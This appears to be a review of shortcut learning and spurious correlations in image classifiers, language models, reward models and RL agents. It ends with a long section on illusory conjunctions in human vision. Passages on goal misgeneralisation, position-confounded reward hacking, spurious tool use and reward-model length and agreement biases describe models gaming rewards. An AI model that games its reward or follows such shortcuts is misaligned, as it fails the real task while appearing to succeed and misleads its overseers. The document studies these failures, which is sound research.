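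Retraining worked better on microscope images of ovarian follicles, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. There were 93 pictures per group, and the network had not memorised them all. For hair colour in portraits, worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8% with reused pictures and rose to 52.1% with generated ones. These results don't show how much of the remaining error comes from missing features and how much from poor retraining data.

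Good retraining data does not need group labels. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, froze a network and looked at held-out examples for which it gave the right label a low probability. They found the few directions in the network's representation along which these examples varied most, and learned a correction to its outputs using only those directions. In tests without group labels, this method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets.

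Since the correction is a weighted sum of the frozen representation, any improvement must come from information the network already encoded. The gains on hospital data were modest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.1% to 78.2% on intensive-care records and from 93.3% to 94.2% on heart patients' records.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also suggests that the reliable feature is present but given too little weight. Whitening rescales a representation so that it varies equally in every direction. This adds no information, but it makes a low-variance feature as easy for a readout to use as a high-variance one.

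### Encoded is not the same as used

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on composite images with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a 7 or 9 at the bottom. The lower digit determined the label, but the upper digit always matched the label in training. The network had 0% accuracy on the worst group, yet a linear readout trained on balanced data could identify the lower digit from the network's representation 99% of the time.

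That readout is a probe with its own fitted weights. Its success shows that the information is available, but not that the network's answers depend on it or that the network learned the feature from examples of it. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the upper digits alone and then fitted probes to the full images. These probes still distinguished 7 from 9 with 92.5% accuracy and coats from dresses with 92.1%, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1 probably develops detectors for strokes and edges that also work on other simple shapes.

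To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained without any exceptions. The network had therefore been using the bird, but the background outweighed it. Its score for a whole picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as we would expect if a readout adds up separate evidence.

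Removing part of a picture can introduce a new cue. Blacking out the upper half of a composite image makes that half look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network may still be using the upper half.

Editing the representation avoids some of this difficulty. Delzer and Bender tested a method that estimates the direction v in which the spurious feature moves the representation, using examples with the same label so that v does not also capture the core feature. With v scaled to length 1, the method replaces each representation z with

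z′ = z − (v·z)v + (v·m)v,

where m is the average representation of examples without the spurious feature. Every picture now has the same value along v, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. If the network's answers change, they depended on something along v. If a probe can read a feature but removing it changes no answers, the network was not using it.

The edit raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 37.3% on the squares, and from 9.2% to 62.6% on tissue slides whose colouring differed between hospitals. This supports the view that the networks relied on the background and the colouring, but it doesn't measure how much, because Delzer and Bender also retrained the later layers after the edit. The edit can also remove core information if the core feature partly shares the direction v. If the network encodes the spurious feature in a second direction as well, the edit doesn't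 remove that copy.

*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy does not show that a network has stopped encoding the spurious feature. Last-layer retraining changes only the last layer's weights, so the rest of the network encodes the feature exactly as before. A later readout trained on biased data could use the feature again.

### Feature strength

Researchers tested which of two features a classifier follows when the two always occur together in training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model classified these passages by language.

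They repeated the test with 37 features of text, such as hedging, jargon and emotional tone, which gave 663 usable pairs. For each pair, with the features matched both ways round, they trained two kinds of classifier, one by fine-tuning the whole model and the other as a linear probe on the frozen representation.

For features A and B, let D(A, B) be the average log-odds with which the classifier follows A instead of B on the two combinations missing from training. The researchers assigned each feature a number s, its feature strength, chosen by least squares so that across all the pairs

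D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result. If language had a strength of 5 and code 2, the log-odds would be about 3, or odds of 20 to 1 in favour of language. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the odds.

To test the predictions, the researchers left out one pair at a time and estimated the strengths from the rest. The feature with the higher estimated strength won in 92.4% of the left-out pairs for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

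A simple calculation shows why one number per feature can be enough for a probe. Suppose that switching from English to Spanish moves the average representation by a vector a, and switching from prose to code moves it by b. Measured from the midpoint, Spanish code lies at (a + b)/2 and English prose at −(a + b)/2. One of the simplest linear readouts uses the difference between these two averages, a + b, as its weights. Spanish prose lies at (a − b)/2, so its score is

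(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = |a|²/2 − |b|²/2.

A feature's strength is half the squared length of its vector, so the readout follows language if the language vector, a, is longer than the other feature's vector, b. The strengths measured in the probes broadly agreed with this: features that moved the average activations further were stronger. A probe cannot change the representation, so when both features are readable and it follows the wrong one, the error comes from the probe's weights.

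This account describes fine-tuned models less well. Their feature strengths correlated only weakly with those of the probes, so a feature's strength depends on how the classifier is trained. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more, but hardly affected a probe that averaged over the passage. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features for both fine-tuned models and probes, so a lie detector could easily learn to detect something else that accompanied the lies in its training data.

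In some cases, assigning each feature a fixed strength cannot explain which one a fine-tuned model follows. When the researchers trained a model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it followed mood. When they paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it followed confidence. For the simple readout, the calculation gives the same dominant feature in both pairings, and such reversals almost never occurred with probes.

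### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label with the highest P(x | y)P(y). In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built generative classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they added noise to a picture, used a diffusion model to predict that noise once for each label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they put a marker for each label at the start of the passage and chose the label whose marker made the passage most probable.

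Li and colleagues argue that a model trained generatively cannot learn only the shortcut, because it has to account for the whole input. In the coloured-shape example, outlines are 80% reliable and colours are 95% reliable. If an ordinary classifier already uses colour, also using outline can lower its average loss by only 0.04. A generative model has to predict the outline as well as the colour, so learning that squares usually have square outlines lowers its loss by 0.19, about five times as much.

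However, the larger reward is not guaranteed. Since red things usually have square outlines, a generative model could learn to predict the outline from the colour instead of from the label. It would then gain only 0.04 by also using the label, the same as the ordinary classifier.

Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch and chose the settings without group labels. The table compares generative classifiers with ordinary training and with the best of three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Accuracy under shift means worst-group accuracy, except for the tissue slides, where it means accuracy at a new hospital. The satellite test images also come from a later period than the training images.

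| Dataset | Ordinary, under shift | Best other method, under shift | Generative, under shift | Ordinary, familiar data | Generative, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| Celebrity portraits | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
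| Online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

On the portraits, the generative classifier's advantage almost disappeared when it was compared with an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people. On the comments, it did better on the worst group but lost almost 11 points on familiar data.

The clearest evidence that the generative classifiers relied less on the shortcut comes from the portraits and comments, not from the largest gain. On both, Li and colleagues found that these classifiers did better under shift than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, accuracy under shift followed the same trend with familiar accuracy as it did for ordinary classifiers, so the generative ones may simply have been better overall.

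Even so, the Waterbirds result suggests that features can be missing when a network starts from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the readout of such a network and reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 79.4% for the generative classifier. Changing the training objective can add a feature to the representation, which retraining the readout cannot do. But the generative classifier also had a different architecture, which may explain part of the difference.

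## The same failure in language models and trained agents

In text, a spurious feature can be a word, the length of the text or the structure of a sentence. Natural language inference gives a simple example. A model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. Yet in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025), a small classifier trained on hypotheses alone was right 61.6% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the same classifier scored 89.4% when it also had the premise.

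### Sentence structure and subject matter

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a less obvious cue, the syntactic template of a prompt, or its sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a participle. If most geography questions in the training data have this structure, a model can learn to give a geographical answer to any prompt with that structure. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same template.

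Such correlations arise easily from the way developers build training data. FlanV2, a collection of instructions with answers, has a different fixed set of templates for each task's examples. Shaib and colleagues call a template t spuriously predictive in a domain d (a subject area or task) when P(t | d) is much larger than P(t).

To separate structure from meaning, they built a dataset of facts from Wikipedia, such as the pair Paris and France. They sorted the pairs by relation, such as country, occupation or genre, and gave each relation its own deliberately vague template. In the country template, for example, the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples.

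The tests used five versions of each sentence. One kept the exact wording, and three kept the parts of speech but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. The fifth was a paraphrase with a different structure. Each pair appeared in its own relation's sentences and in those of a relation from another domain. For example, Paris and France also appeared in the genre sentence. The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models, by number of parameters.

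| Wording | 1B, own domain | 1B, other domain | 7B, own | 7B, other | 13B, own | 13B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

With the exact wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the sentence came from another domain, and it fell most for the largest model. Larger models were better at paraphrases in a pair's own domain, but this advantage mostly disappeared in other domains.

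Shaib and colleagues conclude from the antonym scores that structure can override meaning, but the scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In the antonym version of the country sentence, the first item is said to "lack a superficial detachment" from the second. The two reversals cancel, so the sentence still means the two are connected. The scores for random words also show that structure alone was rarely enough, despite the Paris example.

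The wording was so vague that the choice of sentence was also the main clue to which relation the researchers had in mind. When OLMo 2 received Catalonia in the sentence for "instance of", it answered "province". The test counted this as an error because the correct answer for the pair was "Spain", but "province" fits what that sentence meant in training. The experiment therefore shows that models readily learn to infer a domain from a sentence's form, but not that they would ignore a clearer statement of what the question is about.

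Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models with templates from FlanV2. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and as cross-domain if it did not. They then replaced words in both kinds of template with synonyms. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%, GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

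This method would produce a gap for any model that is sensitive to wording, because it puts the templates that have already failed into the cross-domain group. OLMo 2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before answering. In a separate test, an unrelated template made OLMo 2 less likely to refuse harmful requests.

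### Testing whether a classifier uses a cue

Even if a cue predicts a label in a dataset, a model may not rely on that cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) developed a way to find cues in text and check whether a classifier uses them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, trained on the sentence pairs in MultiNLI.

A larger language model first reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, so anyone can find and count every example that contains the pattern. For MultiNLI, statistical tests on two separate parts of the data reduced 625 proposals to ten cues.

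The next step uses examples in which the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For a cue b that predicts label y, the method measures

P(model answers y | b is present, correct label is not y)

and compares it with a control rate, which is how often the model answers y when b is absent. For the coloured shapes, this would mean counting how often a model calls red circles "square" and comparing that with a rate from pictures without red. All ten cues passed this test in both classifiers.

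A high rate could still come from something else these examples share. In the last step, GPT-4o therefore rewrites each example to remove the cue without changing the correct label. A program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for y falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the cue.

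The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio measures how strongly a cue goes with its label in the data, with 1 meaning no association.

| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implied | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
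| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Left open | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicted | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicted | 5.39 | 6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicted | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But this test had only 27 usable edits and would have detected an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. BERT's probability fell by more for this cue than for some of the confirmed cues, so BERT may well use it. The difference between the classifiers is better evidence, because for three of the cues that BERT used, the effect in RoBERTa was below 3 points in all three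 training runs.

On film reviews, the method found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that strongly predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point on average. None of the 13 testable cues passed. This is what we would expect if BERT judges the sentiment of the whole review.

On the online comments from Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, both classifiers used all ten cues, including mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are relevant to toxicity, so a cue that passes the test may not be spurious. The edits also often removed several cues at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each cue.

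The cues can also replace hand-made group labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of them to form balanced groups of comments and retrained BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about as high as Kirichenko and colleagues had reached using human-labelled groups.

RoBERTa, the newer classifier, scored 74% on HANS, a test in which two sentences share many words but one often does not imply the other. BERT scored about 52%, close to guessing. But on the online comments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy before retraining was 55.7%, about 3 points below BERT's. The method also misses cues that a short program can't express, such as topic or style.

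### Length, confidence and agreement in reward models

Developers also use learned models to train other models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If longer answers won more often in those pairs, the reward model may score length instead of quality, and the language model may learn to write longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length and other simple cues by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for bold text.

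Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench2. For each school mathematics problem, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length and a wordier correct answer. The wordier answers averaged 477 words and the shorter correct ones 171. A reward model that ignored length would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer was short or wordy.

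The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance when the correct and wrong answers were about equally long, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models showed the reverse bias on this test, rejecting a correct answer more often when it was wordy. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected.

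Other biases were present in all five models:

- **Confidence:** putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by 22.6% on average. With wrong answers, the models preferred the confident version to the hesitant one.
- **Agreement:** Fein and colleagues took questions that a model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model was the worst, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.
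- **Position:** in multiple-choice questions, accuracy depended on where the correct answer stood in the list.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by removing the direction for wordiness from a reward model's representation, an edit like Delzer and Bender's. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate set of answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method did not work for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

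Length and quality are hard to separate because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between reward and length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. The paper argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues, so suppressing one can shift training pressure to another. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where they can't pick the better answer by its style.

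### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. The reward can be correct in every training example and still fail to determine what the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstration of this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

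When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different goal. In a capability failure, the agent would instead get stuck or die.

Their formal definition compares the average probability of a path τ through the environment under agents with various goals, p_agt(τ), with its average probability under policies that pursue no goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation means that reward is low but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in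 larger environments.

"Go to the end" is only one description of what the CoinRun agent learned. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent had therefore learned two different shortcuts from one confounded goal.

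Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of a level, and the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. In both cases, varying the coin's position provided the missing evidence that the coin mattered and the end of the level didn't.

Langosco and colleagues also separated the colour and shape of a single object. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in mazes with other objects. Neither feature seems to dominate in general.

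Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Scores given to the objects based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted, in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, which object it would choose more often. These scores resemble the feature strengths that predict which of two text features a classifier follows. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal, as gradient starvation would predict.

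### Confounded cues in language-model agents

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn rewards either by solving the problems or by choosing A.

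They then shuffled the options. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options scored 67%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 31%. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B failed despite being larger than Qwen2.5 7B. All of these models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how current leading models would respond to the same training.

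Some models still worked out the right number before choosing option A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a language model judge found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66% of answers. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found this in 19%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both figures were much higher than after training on shuffled options. In these answers, the model could still solve the problem, and the shortcut affected only its final choice.

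In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single cue on agents that can search the web or run Python code. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. In one version, they put the tag "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" before every factual question. They then gave the agent new mathematics problems, each both with and without the tag.

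On school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web for 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. An agent trained without the tag searched for 1.5% of the tagged problems. The first agent's accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so testing only its final answers would not have revealed the shortcut.

The opposite pairing had little effect. When Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics problems in training tags that suggested code, the tags later raised the use of Python on factual questions by at most 5.2 points. One tag produced a difference of 4.1 points even in an agent trained without tags. They suggest that an agent forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed.

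The meaning of the tag mattered too. Tags suggesting code raised searches on the factual questions by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned that task. The role of skill remains a hypothesis, because the experiment compares only one task the agent improved at with one it did not, and search and Python differ in other ways.

The agent's reward had depended only on its final answer, so useless searches were not penalized. Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. With the penalty, the agent searched in 0.2% of the school mathematics problems, with or without the tag, and its accuracy did not fall.

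## Illusory conjunctions in human vision

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) gives the best-known explanation of illusory conjunctions, the binding errors that people make.

In Treisman and Gelade's theory, the visual system first registers simple features, such as colours and orientations, automatically and across the whole scene at once. It handles colour, orientation and other dimensions separately. Selective attention then moves from place to place, acting as the "glue" that joins the features at each place into a single object.

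Without attention, the visual system has only a list of the colours and shapes present, with no record of which belong together. Yet nobody sees a shape that has no colour. Treisman and Gelade therefore suppose that the visual system joins unattended features too, but by expectation or chance. Expectation prevents many errors, since people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. If expectation doesn't help and there are n objects with different colours and shapes, random pairing gives any one shape the wrong colour in (n − 1)/n of cases, which is half the time for two objects and three quarters of the time for four.

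Much of the original evidence came from search times. In one experiment, six people searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. In one condition, they looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so they could not find it by colour or letter alone. In another, they looked among the same Ts and Xs for anything that was either blue or an S.

Searching for the green T took about 60 milliseconds per letter checked. Each extra letter added 0.43 times as much delay when the target was present as when it was absent. The expected ratio is about a half if people check letters one at a time and stop when they find the target. In the search for a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds when the target was present.

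Treisman and Gelade also suggested that long practice might create a single detector for a combination such as "green T", so that people could find it without attention. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2026 symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, Tse and colleagues reported that practice makes search times depend much less on the number of letters or shapes. But the improvement carried over to combinations that people had not practised, which a detector for one combination would not explain.

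Slow search shows that combinations are harder to find than single features, but it doesn't show that unattended features separate from their objects. Earlier findings that people sometimes respond to the meaning of unattended words also seemed to contradict the theory, because a word is a combination of features. Treisman and Gelade replied that such responses occurred on only 5–30% of trials, and that one or two features of an expected word might be enough to trigger them.

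### Digits first, coloured shapes second

Treisman and Schmidt tested the prediction about unattended features more directly in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982). *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of their experiments. A brief display showed four shapes in two rows, with a black digit on either side. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, large or small, filled or hollow, and each had a different colour. A marker then appeared where one of the shapes had been.

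People reported the digits first and then described the marked shape. The researchers had told them that the digits mattered most and that they should spread their attention across the whole area between the digits. These instructions were meant to stop people from attending to one shape at a time.

People reported that the marked shape had a feature from one of the other shapes more often than they reported a feature absent from the display. This difference disappeared in a further experiment without the digits, as the theory predicts if attending to single shapes prevents these errors.

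However, the two experiments also differed in how long the display lasted, how soon people could answer and whether they knew where to look, as Navon and Ehrlich (1995) point out in *Illusory conjunctions*. In the experiment without digits, a cue showed the location of the shape in advance. Any of these differences might have removed the errors.

### Correcting for guesses

Some wrong answers are guesses that happen to match another object's colour. To estimate how many, suppose a display contains two letters in different colours, chosen from four possible colours. A person recognises one letter, the target, but guesses its colour. A quarter of these guesses will be right, a quarter will name the other letter's colour and half will name one of the two absent colours. Guessing therefore produces half as many reports of the other letter's colour as of absent colours, which gives the correction

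illusory conjunctions = reports of the other letter's colour − ½ × reports of an absent colour.

If people report the other letter's colour on 12% of trials and an absent colour on 8%, guessing accounts for 4 of the 12 percentage points, so the estimated rate of illusory conjunctions is 8%.

The correction assumes that people who guess choose equally among all four colours. Someone who saw that the other letter was red would not guess red for the target, so the formula can subtract too much and even produce a negative rate. It can also subtract too little. Someone who noticed both colours but not which letter had which would guess wrong between the two half the time. The formula counts those errors as illusory conjunctions, although the person may never have seen a letter in the wrong colour.

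### Close neighbours

Many studies of illusory conjunctions placed the objects close together, which allows another explanation. In crowding, nearby objects make it hard to recognise something that people could easily recognise on its own. The effect grows stronger away from the point where a person is looking. An object is typically crowded by anything closer to it than about half its distance from that point, so a letter 4 degrees out is vulnerable to neighbours within about 2 degrees. (A degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.)

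Henderson and McClelland argue that crowding can explain most or all errors between close neighbours. They cite an experiment by Prinzmetal and colleagues in which people reported the colour of a letter in a tight row of four. People often gave it a neighbour's colour, whether or not they had a demanding second task and whether the row was visible for 0.15 seconds or 15 seconds. Lack of attention is unlikely to cause errors that persist through 15 seconds of looking.

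Crowding may still involve a failure of binding. *When periphery rules* reports that errors about the colour of a crowded T were unrelated to errors about its tilt. If people had mistaken a neighbour for the target, they should have reported both the neighbour's colour and its tilt. The result suggests that crowding affects colour and tilt before the visual system joins them. Errors that mix the features of close neighbours may therefore be real binding errors, but they do not support the claim that attention prevents such errors.

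Objects too far apart to crowd each other provide the more useful test. Treisman and Schmidt, and later Cohen and Ivry in 1989, found errors at such distances. Cohen and Ivry showed people two digits and two coloured letters, and people mainly confused the letters' colours when both letters lay between the digits. This fits the idea of attention as a spotlight. If people widen the spotlight to cover both digits, it also covers everything between them, and the visual system may join any of the features inside it.

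### Henderson and McClelland's experiments

Henderson and McClelland began by repeating Cohen and Ivry's experiment. The 18 participants first saw two asterisks, one on each side of the centre, marking where digits would appear. The digits replaced the asterisks, and about 50 milliseconds later two coloured letters also appeared, one on each side. One letter, the target, was an X or an F, and the other was always an O. After about 130 milliseconds, a pattern of coloured squares covered the display. Participants reported both digits and then the target's identity and colour.

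They then varied the task in four more experiments, each with 17 to 20 people. The table gives the estimated rate of illusory conjunctions after the correction for guessing. The last two columns show how much higher the rate was when a letter lay just inside the digit on the same side of the display, towards the centre, than when it lay just outside. These two columns cover only displays with the digits 1.6 degrees from the centre.

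| Experiment and task | Estimated rate | Increase with target inside | Increase with other letter inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report digits, then letter | 5.1% | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 2. Ignore digits | −0.9% | 0.9 | −2.2 |
| 3. Report letter, then digits | 1.4% | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| 4. Report digits, then letter, with more trials | 5.2% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 5. Order announced afterwards: digits first | 8.6% | 4.6 | 0.9 |
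| 5. Order announced afterwards: letter first | 5.4% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The rates of 5.1% and above were statistically significant, as were the increases of 3.5 points and above. Even the significant rates are small. If pairing the features of two letters at random produces an error half the time, a rate of 5.1% means people paired features at random on only about a tenth of trials.

Experiment 4 also tested whether people were noticing the colours but guessing the letter. Such a guess counts as an illusory conjunction only if the person guesses the right letter. Henderson and McClelland doubled the number of possible targets from two to four, which should have halved lucky guesses. The estimated rate of illusory conjunctions hardly changed, so these guesses were probably not the main source of the errors.

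In Experiment 2, the digits were still on the screen but people ignored them, and the illusory conjunctions vanished. Seeing the digits was therefore not enough to cause the errors. However, the task had become easier, so Henderson and McClelland made the letters fainter and halved the viewing time to keep accuracy at about 80%, and these changes might also have affected the errors. Shorter viewing could have led to more guessing, which would hide a small effect, although the share of answers naming the other letter's colour did not rise.

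### Misperceived or misremembered?

People in Treisman and Schmidt's experiment had to remember the coloured shapes while they reported the digits, so they might have seen each shape correctly and then forgotten which colour it had. Treisman and Gelade had already acknowledged that features could become separated from each other in memory, and Tsal, in 1989, and Navon and Ehrlich argued that memory might explain the errors.

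Experiment 3 seemed to support them. When people always reported the letter before the digits, the estimated rate fell to 1.4%, which was not significantly above zero. But people who know they will report the letter first may also give it more attention. Participants' accuracy on the digits was 83% in Experiment 3, compared with 93% in Experiment 1, even though the instructions still gave the digits priority.

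Experiment 5 separated these explanations by telling people the order of the answers only after the display had disappeared. They had to report the digits first on 80% of trials, so they had good reason to keep prioritizing them. The estimated rate of errors was still 5.4% when they had to report the letter first, so the errors can occur without reporting the digits first.

Memory may still contribute. The rate was higher when the digits came first, and people took longer to give all their answers when the order was unexpected (15.1 seconds, compared with 11.5). They may have forgotten something while they adjusted to the change. But a pure memory account would also have to explain why errors depended on the target's location, even though people had to remember the same amount wherever it appeared.

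### The shadow of attention

If attention works like a spotlight stretched between the digits, the visual system should mix the colours of two letters mainly when both are inside it, so moving either letter outside should reduce the errors. But in Henderson and McClelland's experiments, the target's position mattered much more than the other letter's.

In Experiment 4, which gives the clearest comparison, one letter lay between the digits and the other lay outside them on the opposite side. The estimated rate was 3.1 points higher, and accuracy 4.7 points lower, when the target was the letter between the digits than when it was the outer letter. The layout was the same in both cases and only the letters' roles changed. A spotlight account cannot easily explain this difference, because the two letters' colours were equally available or unavailable for mixing each time. It would also have to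 explain why people did worse on a target inside the supposedly attended area.

Crowding by the digits does not explain the pattern either. The digits were 1.6 degrees from the centre, close enough to crowd a letter at 2.4 degrees but not one at 0.8 degrees. Crowding should therefore have hurt performance more on the outer targets, but people did worse on the inner ones. Crowding also does not depend on attention to the neighbouring items, whereas the difference between inner and outer targets disappeared when people ignored the digits.

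Henderson and McClelland propose instead that attending to a digit creates a "shadow" on the side nearer the point of gaze. The visual system has trouble joining a letter in this shadow to its own colour, and the letter can take on a colour from elsewhere. That colour can come from inside or outside the digits, since the shadow interferes with joining features but does not hide them. The account therefore predicts that only the target's position matters.

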